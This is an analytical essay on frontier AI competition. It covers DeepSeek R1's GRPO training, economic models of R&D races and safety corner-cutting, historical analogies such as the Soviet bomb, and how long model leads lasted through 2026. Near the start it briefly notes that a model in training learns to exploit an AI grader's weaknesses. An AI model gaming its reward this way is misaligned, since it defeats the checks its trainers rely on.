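At each training step, the team gave the model 32 questions and had it write 16 answers to each. They graded the answers with simple rules. Final answers to math problems had to match the known ones, code had to pass a set of tests, and in both cases the model had to put its reasoning in the required place. The team did not use another AI model to grade these problems because, in their experience, a model in training learns to exploit such a grader's weaknesses.

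The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. It calculates

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones and less likely to write ones like the wrong ones. An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO doesn't need one, which saves a lot of memory and computing.

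R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other methods, although nobody had taught it to. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

The team fixed this in the final model, R1, by adding several training stages. They first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next they had the model write many answers, kept the best and trained it on those and on ordinary writing tasks. These came to about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME,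 a little above OpenAI's published score for o1.

### Had the rivals already started?

Very little of this recipe could have come from OpenAI's post. DeepSeek had published the GRPO algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in a paper on training models to do mathematics. Guo and colleagues credit Junxiao Song with both proposing the algorithm and introducing rule-based rewards for maths. So DeepSeek already had an important part of the method when OpenAI showed what that method could achieve at scale.

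Other labs had also done related work:

- Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems when a prompt leads them to write out their steps.
- In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to prove mathematical statements.
- Anthropic's chatbot was already writing some hidden "thinking" text before its answers in the months before o1, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article adds that o1 took the technique much further.
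- Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 appeared on the same day as R1. Its team also trained the model on long chains of thought before starting reinforcement learning, as *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, from the same newsletter, explains.

OpenAI's project was not a complete secret before September either, as there were already rumours of a model codenamed "strawberry" (Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*).

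Ten weeks is very little time to assemble a team, develop a method and train a competitive model from nothing, so DeepSeek and probably Google were already working on something similar. Seeing o1 most likely led them to give that work more people and chips. But we can't tell from the gap between o1 and R1 how much time o1 saved DeepSeek. DeepSeek took a little over four months after o1, and nobody knows whether it would otherwise have taken five months or two years.

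DeepSeek may also have benefited from OpenAI's output. Guo and colleagues say that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from these indirectly. They say they did not deliberately add such material in the last phase of V3's pretraining. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek deliberately trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Even if it did, DeepSeek could not simply have collected o1's raw reasoning, because OpenAI never showed it to users.

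OpenAI's secrecy about its method gave it only a short advantage. DeepSeek's paper gave every other lab a working method, and DeepSeek also released smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. A lab starting work on reasoning models in February 2025 already had OpenAI's evidence that they worked, and could learn how to build one from DeepSeek. Withholding a method doesn't stop a follower from working out a similar one and publishing it.

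### GPT-3 and the labs that already had the means

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT or o1, Ben Cottier tried to measure how much one lab's success had helped the others. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises this work, which he did for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He studied nine language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020. Seven were similar to GPT-3 in design and at least roughly as capable, and two were clearly weaker. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the study, using public sources and consulting about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on developing large language models.

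DeepMind was the first to produce a better model than GPT-3. It finished Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but did not announce it for another year. Meta was the first to succeed in deliberately copying GPT-3, in May 2022. Cottier estimated that the final training run of Meta's model cost about $1.7 million in computing, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, partly because chips had improved.

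For most organisations, the main obstacles to building a model like GPT-3 were the cost of computing and a shortage of people with the right experience. Google and DeepMind, which had not yet merged, could easily afford the computing and had plenty of experienced people. Cottier concluded that they had lacked only the insight that such models were so useful and would improve so predictably with size. Once they saw this, they trained their own.

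Cottier's figures for technical details are much smaller. He estimated that publishing all the settings of a training run saves a copier about 8% of the computing cost. The lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, by about two months, but Meta by only about two weeks. If he is right, technical details help weaker groups more than strong labs, which gain most from learning that a model is worth building.

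*Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the same study, gives Cottier's main estimate. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. He could not tell whether the cause was inside knowledge before publication, the GPT-3 paper itself or the excitement afterwards. The excitement grew most when people began posting examples of GPT-3's output on Twitter, not when the paper came out.

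The people he consulted support both sides. One researcher, whom he did not name, thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that the team behind Gopher had begun scaling up its language models soon after Irving joined in October 2019, "but GPT-3 did add an organizational push". By that account, DeepMind had already started, and GPT-3 made it take the work more seriously. The announcement of o1 may have had much the same effect on labs already experimenting with reasoning.

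Cottier also estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected. This estimate is less reliable than it looks, because it is a weighted average of three very different figures. Cottier gave a 30% weight to 25 months, based on the average trend in computing, 50% to two months, based on a version of that trend adjusted for unusually large models, and 20% to 12 months, based on the unnamed researcher's remark. A reader who preferred the adjusted trend would conclude that GPT-3 was hardly early.

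He wrote that many of his conclusions rested on logic and intuition, without much hard evidence, and that he was generalising from a few cases in one narrow field. His figure of six months is a careful guess, but it is more useful than a bare claim that GPT-3 "accelerated" its rivals, because he gave a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The study also describes conditions that have since changed. In 2020 Google and DeepMind could be unsure that larger language models were worth the money, but by 2026 every frontier lab had built its business on them. A leader can still surprise its rivals with a new technique, as OpenAI did with o1, but they are unlikely to learn anything from it as basic as what they learned from GPT-3.

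Cottier thought it 70% likely that the top labs would publish less, and OpenAI's post on o1 shows how much less it was disclosing by 2024. Meanwhile, other companies began giving away much stronger models. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3. Three years later, anyone could download Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which challenged the best closed models at tasks that require hundreds of steps with software tools, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*. Artificial Analysis, a testing company quoted by Willison, gave Kimi K2 Thinking 93% on a simulated customer-service test, the highest score the company had measured. Rivals can examine and build on a model they can download, which OpenAI's rivals could not do with GPT-3.

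### The Soviet bomb before and after Hiroshima

The AI labs saw the demonstration and got the technical knowledge at nearly the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The Soviet atomic project is easier to study because Soviet spies supplied much of the technical knowledge before the United States demonstrated the bomb.

Most of what follows comes from the historian David Holloway, who used Soviet archives and interviewed many of the participants. *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995) summarises his book. In September 1941, a spy in London told Moscow that Britain had decided to build an atomic bomb. A year later, Stalin restarted the nuclear research that the German invasion had interrupted (Holloway, *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, 2004). The project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, read the intelligence reports and steered his colleagues towards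 promising ideas without telling them the source. By June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, had sent Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

The Soviet leaders still did not hurry, even after Fuchs reported that the Americans planned to test the bomb in July and then use it against Japan. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money on something that would never work. He was like the rival who gives an approach a 20% chance, and better information about the method did not change his mind.

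The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August Stalin set up a special committee to run the Soviet bomb project. He told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to ask for whatever he liked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and by 1950 the CIA thought as many as 460,000 people were working on the project.

Espionage still saved the Soviets a good deal of time. The best estimates in Carnegie Quarterly are that without it they would have built their bomb in 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than they did. But according to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov's deputy and his team had to check everything Fuchs had sent because they could not be sure it was reliable. Holloway argues that the Soviet physicists could use the stolen material so well only because their own research was already advanced. They later developed the hydrogen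 bomb without useful intelligence.

The demonstration's effect has no similar estimate in years, because nobody knows when Stalin would have expanded the project without it. The timing makes it very likely that Hiroshima caused the expansion. But it did more than prove that a bomb would work:

- It frightened Stalin, who expected the Americans to use their monopoly to dictate the peace. This was competitive pressure.
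- It came as the war was ending, which freed people and factories for other work.
- It was followed within days by the Smyth Report, an official American account of the project that helped Soviet scientists choose between possible methods.

The Soviets had already begun work on an atomic bomb before Hiroshima. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that they worked on a laboratory scale from early 1943 until the end of the war. The bombing of Hiroshima led them to expand that work to an industrial scale.

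Knowing that something can be built doesn't replace the materials and factories needed to build it. The bombings of August 1945 showed that an atomic bomb was possible, but the historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that limited uranium and heavy industry slowed the Soviet project most. An American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Every later nuclear state has known from the start that the bomb would work, yet none has built one faster than the Manhattan Project did. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing, because most of those states had far fewer resources than the wartime United States. AI labs face a similar limit in chips and data centres.

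### What a withdrawal can and cannot undo

When a lab withdraws, its rivals lose only its future demonstrations. If OpenAI had closed the day after it released o1-preview, its rivals would still have known that reasoning models worked and roughly how to make them.

When a lab doesn't demonstrate a technique, its rivals go without that evidence until another lab provides it. If a leader would have shown a new technique in January, and another lab would show it independently in May, the leader's withdrawal means the rest of the field learns about the technique four months late. In late 2026, when several labs were close together and working on similar methods, another lab would probably have replaced many missing demonstrations about as quickly.

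The delay could be much longer if the leader was the only lab willing to take the risk. In the investment example, a rival that gave the approach a 20% chance of working would have waited nearly two years for the cost to fall. Cottier thought that OpenAI reached GPT-3 before Google mainly because it was willing to spend the money. So rivals may lose more evidence about what works if the lab that drops out is one that keeps pursuing ideas they reject, rather than one that is a few months ahead on a shared path.

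A lab's withdrawal can also spread information. When a lab closes, its researchers may join competitors and bring methods the lab had kept secret. And if a lab explains that it is stopping because it found its newest model frightening, every rival learns that such a model can be built.

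## Do rivals work harder or less when a leader pulls ahead or drops out?

A lab that withdraws stops putting competitive pressure on its rivals. Whether they then slow down depends on how they were responding to that pressure, which economists have studied since the late 1970s. Most of their models describe patent races, in which firms spend money on research and the first to finish wins. In some models, a firm that falls behind spends more to catch up, which economists call action-reaction. In others, it spends less and falls further behind, which they call increasing dominance. A firm just behind the leader often has good reason to keep competing, while one far behind may do better to save its money.

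### How the gap affects effort

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* predicts that a follower will drop out, even if it is only slightly behind, when the leader can make sure of staying ahead until the end. Suppose two labs are building the same system and one is a month ahead. If the leader can see its rival speed up and can always respond in time, the rival will spend more and still come second. The rival should compete only if it has some way to jump into the lead.

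Research is rarely that predictable. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) model a race in which more effort makes the next step more likely but never certain. In their main model, which has two competitors and a single measure of who is ahead, the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows.

A simple race shows why. Suppose the first firm to get three steps ahead wins a prize of 100, neither firm minds waiting for it, and doubling the speed of research quadruples its running cost. If each firm chooses its best speed given what the other is doing, their speeds are as follows, where 100 is the speed of each firm when the two are level.

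| Gap between the firms | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Combined speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| One step | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Two steps | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

The follower works less hard because catching up would lead to expensive competition. When the firms are level, each has an even chance of winning 100, but after future research costs the position is worth only about 20 to each. A position one step behind is worth about 4.5, so the follower gains 16 by drawing level. A leader one step ahead gains 32 by moving two steps ahead, because it then avoids most of the competition.

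In this race, the follower slows down when the leader pulls away, the reverse of the pacesetter effect. The firms push each other hardest when they are level. If a third firm were level with the follower, a distant leader's exit would leave two well-matched firms competing for first place, and both might speed up.

Other work supports the link between closeness and effort. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) studied a two-stage race between two firms. They also found that the leader does more research than the follower, and that both do more if the follower catches up. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had randomly and anonymously paired volunteers play such races in a laboratory. On average, the volunteers invested most when they were tied.

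The prediction that followers ease off is less secure. In many of the older models, past research that has not yet succeeded does not improve a firm's chance of success. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) lets firms build up knowledge, and under some conditions the firm behind then works to catch up. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) adds the option of a risky move, and a follower that is not too far behind stays in the race in the hope that this move will bring it level.

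Doraszelski's assumption suits AI better than the coin toss, because a lab that loses one round keeps its staff, code and chips for the next. AI also has no agreed finish line, and a lab in second or third place can still sell its models. Both facts make a close follower less likely to give up. A company several years behind, with little money, is more like the distant follower in the table.

### When competition becomes fiercer

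*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries in which innovation goes on indefinitely, unlike a patent race, which ends when somebody wins. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart in technology. If the leader takes another step, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology and stays one step behind, so the leader has nothing to gain from research and does none. The follower can do research to catch up, and also has some chance of catching up without it by copying.

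Level firms may collude and share the profits, or undercut each other until the profits are gone. The model measures competition, c, by how much of a leader's profit a firm loses by being merely level. It runs from ½, where level firms collude fully, to 1, where they make no profit at all. If π is the leader's profit and h is the rate of free copying, the rates of innovation are

level firm: n = √(h² + 2cπ) − h

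follower: m = √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n.

With π = 0.5 and h = 0.2, a level firm's rate of innovation rises from 0.53 to 0.82 as competition goes from its lowest to its highest value, because getting ahead becomes the only way to make money. A follower's rate drops from 0.42 to 0.29, because catching up would only put it in a price war. Industries also spend more time with one firm ahead when competition is fierce. So the overall rate of innovation can rise with competition and then fall, forming an upside-down U.

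Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 firms listed in London, from 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked near the middle of the observed range of competition. To check that competition was the cause, they used changes that government policy had forced on particular industries, such as privatisations, and found the same shape. They also found it when they used research spending instead of patents, but they had too little data for that result to be statistically significant.

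Unlike these firms, a leading AI lab keeps doing research at full speed. The study also compares industries with more or less competition and doesn't examine the effect of a firm leaving. But it suggests that rivals may respond differently to the same exit. If price competition eases after a lab leaves, labs that were level with each other have less need to innovate to escape competition, while those behind have more to gain by catching up.

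### One competitor fewer

The simplest model in which to remove a firm is a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Several firms compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses how much to spend, loses the money whatever happens, and wins with a probability equal to its share of total spending. A firm that spends x when everyone together spends X can expect a profit of

V × x/X − x.

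Each firm spends until another dollar would raise its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. With n equal firms, each spends V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n. The last column below shows the exit multiplier, assuming progress is proportional to spending.

| Firms before the exit | Each spends | Total | Fall in total when one leaves | Exit multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.160V | 0.800V | 6% | 0.31 |
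| 4 | 0.188V | 0.750V | 11% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.222V | 0.667V | 25% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.250V | 0.500V | 100% | 2.00 |

When three firms become two, each survivor raises its spending from 0.222V to 0.25V, because an extra dollar now improves its chances more. Total spending still falls by 25%, from 0.667V to 0.5V. When two firms become one, spending falls to almost nothing, because the last firm needs no more than that to win the prize.

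By this arithmetic, one lab leaving would make little difference to a field of five or six similar labs. But the calculation depends heavily on assuming that the firms are equal, the prize is fixed, and no firm learns from its rivals.

Suppose one of three labs gets twice as much out of each dollar as the other two. In this contest, it produces 60% of the field's effort and discourages its rivals, because their spending buys them little chance of winning. If the strong lab leaves, each rival raises its effort by 56%, so the field loses 37.5% of its effort instead of 60%. The multiplier is about 0.63, lower than for three equal firms.

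Effort collapses at the end because the prize is fixed. A real company with no competitors could still earn more by improving its product, so it would slow down but not stop. In AI, the prize also depends on what investors and managers believe they can build, and the feasibility signal can change those beliefs.

In the earlier example of three equal firms, the departing one might have been supplying the evidence that each new generation of models was worth building. If losing that evidence lowers the value that the two survivors place on the next prize to 0.8V, each spends 0.2V, less than before the exit, and total spending falls by 40%. The multiplier is 1.2. The survivors spend less than before if the expected prize shrinks by more than a ninth, the point at which the smaller prize exactly cancels the extra effort they would otherwise have made. Their spending could also become less productive,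 because they would have to test approaches that the leader would have tested for them. The loss would be smaller if they took over the departing lab's staff or chips.

A ninth is small, so even modest learning from the leader could overturn the standard result. But if another lab soon supplied the same evidence, the prize would stay near V and the standard result would hold.

### Racing by cutting safety

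Competitive pressure can also make a lab cut its precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. When μ is larger, winning depends more on capability and less on cutting corners on safety.

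The last parameter is enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The equilibrium risk depends on what the teams know about one another. The figures below come from the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
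| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or when teams have more information about capabilities. A team that knows nothing must weigh a small gain in its chances of winning against a certain loss of safety, while a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team gives up only as much safety as it must to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1.

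There are exceptions. Extra teams reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own strength, because the best of many teams is seldom weak enough to need shortcuts. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little (a small μ).

In the public case, a team's exit lowers the risk if it widens the gap between the top two teams and raises the risk if it narrows that gap. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.8, 1.0 and 0.9, with enmity at 1. The first team leads by 0.8, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk is 20%. If it withdraws, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and the risk rises to 90%. If the second team's capability were 1.7 instead, the first team would start with a lead of only 0.1 and a risk of 90%, and its withdrawal would cut the risk to 20%.

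AI labs publish test scores, so they resemble teams that know one another's strength, although they know less about rivals' unreleased models. Unlike labs, the teams in the model make a single choice, cannot spend more to become more capable, and learn nothing from each other about how to build the system. "Information" in the model means knowing how strong a rival is, which is different from the feasibility signal. The model also doesn't include time, so it can suggest how careful the winner will be but not how soon anyone will win.

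### Disk-drive makers behind the leader

The hard disk drive industry is convenient for testing theories about races between companies, because engineers can rank drives by how much data they store in a given area. The company with the densest drive could take customers from its rivals.

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk drive manufacturers trailing the leader innovated more. He controlled for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many new entrants, as one would expect if it came from rivalry between a few competitors.

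This is the opposite of what Harris and Vickers predicted. Lerner thought it agreed with Jennifer Reinganum's work, in which the leader has less to gain from an invention than its challengers do. A leader that brings out a better drive mostly replaces its own sales, whereas a challenger takes sales from someone else. Igami modelled competition among disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998. He estimated that established firms' reluctance to replace their own products explained at least 51% of the delay between newcomers' innovations and theirs. The established firms held back despite having lower costs and a strong motive to innovate before their rivals.

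In the disk-drive industry, too, firms close behind the leaders tended to catch up during the 1970s and 1980s, while those further behind were more likely to leave, according to *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000). The paper also cites a count of about 40 disk-drive firms that former employees of existing manufacturers had started over 20 years, roughly a quarter of all entrants. Some challengers therefore began with know-how from the firms they were trying to catch.

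*Is AI like disk drives*, a forum discussion, asks whether AI companies behave in the same way. One contributor tentatively suggests that small gaps lead to a close race and large ones to something like a monopoly, but says the boundary between the two is hard to place. Google before ChatGPT looks like one of Lerner's leaders because it had a search business to protect. A lab that mainly sells access to its best model has less reason to hold back a better one, because customers could move to a competitor's model if the lab didn't replace its own.

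Lerner's result gives some support to the idea that followers work hard when they have a leader to catch. It doesn't establish that the leader caused the extra work, since followers may have innovated more because they had less to lose.

### Drug companies after a rival's failure

Pharmaceutical research provides closer evidence on what happens when a competitor drops out, because firms have to disclose much of what they are testing and the news that a rival has ended a project arrives on a known date. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects, each consisting of one drug aimed at one disease, in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works.

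He distinguished rivals competing for the same patients from rivals using the same biological mechanism. When a rival for the same patients drops out, the survivors should benefit because more of the market is left to them. But if the rival was using the same mechanism, its exit may be a sign that the mechanism doesn't work. He then compared each project's chance of being shut down in the two quarters after a rival's termination with that of similar projects that had not lost a rival.

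| The terminated project's relation to the surviving one | Change in the survivor's rate of termination |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change on average |

Companies ended about 1.2% of projects each quarter on average, so most projects continued even when that rate doubled. But a competitor's failure clearly discouraged companies more than the less crowded market attracted them. In 2018, after Incyte announced that a cancer drug had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own. NewLink partly attributed its decision to Incyte's failure.

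When a purely commercial rival dropped out, firms became significantly more likely to continue, but only in markets with few other rivals. Presumably, having one less competitor in those markets substantially raised the profit they could expect.

If a lab gave up because its method had stopped working, the case would resemble the failure of a drug with the same mechanism, and rivals might well abandon similar work. A lab that stops for ethical reasons or under government pressure gives its rivals no technical reason to doubt their own methods. That case is closer to a drug company losing a rival for the same patients, when most companies carried on and some became more determined. A temporary halt like those of 2026 gives rivals even less reason to abandon a project.

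Krieger also found signs that companies value rivals as a source of information. Firms with many competitors using the same mechanism appeared to take weaker projects into phase II. He explains that they could expect to learn from the others' results before spending all the money. For the same reason, an AI lab might be more willing to try a risky approach if others are trying it too, and less willing after they stop.

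His study measures whether firms stopped or continued, but it doesn't show whether the firms that continued worked faster or spent more. Drug companies also have patents, which limit copying and pressure them to finish before the patents expire. An AI lab can move staff and chips between projects without announcing it, so an outsider might miss a similar response.

### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

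The American atomic bomb project continued at full speed after its original rival had dropped out. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of that year after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

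Germany surrendered in May 1945, and Los Alamos tested its first bomb in July. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, testified in 1954 that the staff had never worked harder to speed things up than in the months after the surrender.

They had other reasons to go on. The United States was still fighting Japan, the government had spent close to $2 billion, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Many of the scientists also wanted to know whether the bomb would work. The German threat had helped get the project started and funded, but by late 1944 the factories existed and the work no longer depended on that threat.

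*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), which preceded their model with uncertainty, finds that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner, if at all, only in the first stage. The Manhattan Project fits this pattern fairly well, although one wartime case cannot confirm the theory.

The German case also shows that even a weak rival can exert pressure. American scientists hurried because of what they believed Germany was doing, much as OpenAI seems to have hurried because of a rumour about Anthropic. A lab's withdrawal would therefore relieve pressure on its rivals only if they believed it had stopped.

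AI labs have commitments that would outlast a competitor, including data centres under construction and promises to investors. But a lab has to keep raising money, which a secret wartime government project did not have to do. A rival's exit is more likely to affect data centres that the remaining labs have not yet ordered than those they have nearly finished.

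## Do rivals still need a leader to push them?

In December 2022 Google reorganised itself in response to one competing product. By 2026 a frontier lab had several competitors with models about as good as its own, and any of them could take its customers. If the pressure on a lab now comes from four or five companies and one of them left, even the leader, that pressure would ease only a little.

The best models are now closer together. In March 2026, the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in Arena's user votes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. Against DeepSeek, which was 79 points behind, they would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 61% of the time.

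### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days. Epoch counted 17 leading models after that, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in the spring of 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest leads were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini, 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 61 for GPT-5. Some changes at the top mean little, because Epoch counts any increase in the score, however small.

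The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two possible explanations for these figures. GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead, or competition may have become much fiercer since. Both are probably true. The article also says that the lead changed hands 17 times, but this overstates the turnover among companies because Epoch counts models. Going by Epoch's scores and release dates, about half of the changes replaced one OpenAI model with another. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI seems to have held first place except for two periods of roughly three weeks each, when Google led with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Gemini 3 Pro.

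In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught up with GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's scores. ProPakistani reported that it led by 161 points to 160, the first lead for an Anthropic model since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In another edition of the scores, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error.

So OpenAI led for most of this period, but never by much. We can use the same scores to estimate roughly what the field would have lost without it. For six of OpenAI's leading models, the table shows how long it took another company to release a model that scored as high.

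| OpenAI model | Released | Score | First match from another company | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 14 weeks |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 12 weeks |
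| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 0.3 points lower | 7 weeks |

If OpenAI had been absent and its rivals had kept the same release dates, the best available model would usually have been two to three and a half months behind the actual best, but the field would have improved at much the same rate. Without Google, the best model would have fallen behind twice, by about three weeks each time. Without Anthropic, there would have been almost no delay until June 2026, at least on this index.

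However, this is the loss from OpenAI's exit if OpenAI had no effect on its rivals' pace. Google, for example, might have released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, later without o1. The table also leaves out competition in particular markets, because it relies on a general index. Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that, by some counts, Anthropic had a larger share of the business market for coding than OpenAI by late 2025. OpenAI could lose customers to Anthropic and still rank first on Epoch's list.

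Companies further back have kept up too. Since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Meta fell a long way behind and then nearly caught up, whereas a distant follower in the patent-race models would have stopped spending. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 14 points less than OpenAI's o3, a gap of nearly a year's progress at the time. A year later its Muse Spark was about 3 points behind the leader. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among the labs, after Anthropic and OpenAI.

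### DeepSeek R1 pushed from behind

DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American companies more than most new leading models have, although it never led and scored 3 points below o1 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek gave the model away, and it had said that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million. Within a week of R1's release on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's store, according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value.

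That evening Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price and promised, "we will pull up some releases". He added that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap (TweakTown, *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'*), and that he expected demand for AI to keep growing, so computing power would still matter (Mezha, 2025). Nearly a year later he disclosed that OpenAI had declared a "code red" over DeepSeek as well (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO*).

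It is hard to find a model that reached customers sooner because of R1. BGR guessed in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) that Altman meant the o3 family, which OpenAI had already unveiled. OpenAI released o3-mini four days after his post, but when it announced the model on 20 December, it had already said to expect it around the end of January. The full o3 came out only in mid-April, after OpenAI decided in February not to release it separately and then reversed that decision.

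The clearer changes were to the product. OpenAI made o3-mini its first reasoning model available without a subscription, and in February it began showing users more of the model's reasoning, as DeepSeek already did. In a later interview quoted by The AI Corner, a newsletter, Altman said that R1 had not been a big research update inside OpenAI, though he credited DeepSeek with some smart product choices. Altman has an interest in playing down a rival's research, but what OpenAI did is consistent with his account.

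Prices fell, though perhaps no faster than they would have anyway. OpenAI charged developers 63% less for o3-mini than it had originally charged for o1-mini, released 20 weeks earlier. DeepSeek charged about half as much for R1 as OpenAI did for o3-mini. In the same interview, Altman estimated that the price of a given level of intelligence falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would fall 59% in 20 weeks, which accounts for nearly all of OpenAI's cut. Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month after R1 at the same price as the model it replaced.

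If a good model could be trained cheaply, companies had a reason to spend less on chips, and this was why Nvidia's shares fell. None of the large buyers cut its plans:

- Microsoft had announced $80 billion for its financial year on 3 January, before R1.
- Meta announced $60 billion to $65 billion on 24 January, four days after R1. Mark Zuckerberg told investors the following week that it was too early to say what DeepSeek meant for spending, and that he still expected heavy investment to be an advantage.
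- Alphabet announced $75 billion on 4 February, 43% more than it had spent in 2024.
- Amazon announced about $100 billion on 6 February.

Companies prepare budgets of this size over months, so R1 is very unlikely to have raised them. American labs responded to R1 with product changes, some attention from engineers and a promise about release dates that had little visible effect. They would have done most of this work anyway, in a different order.

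### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

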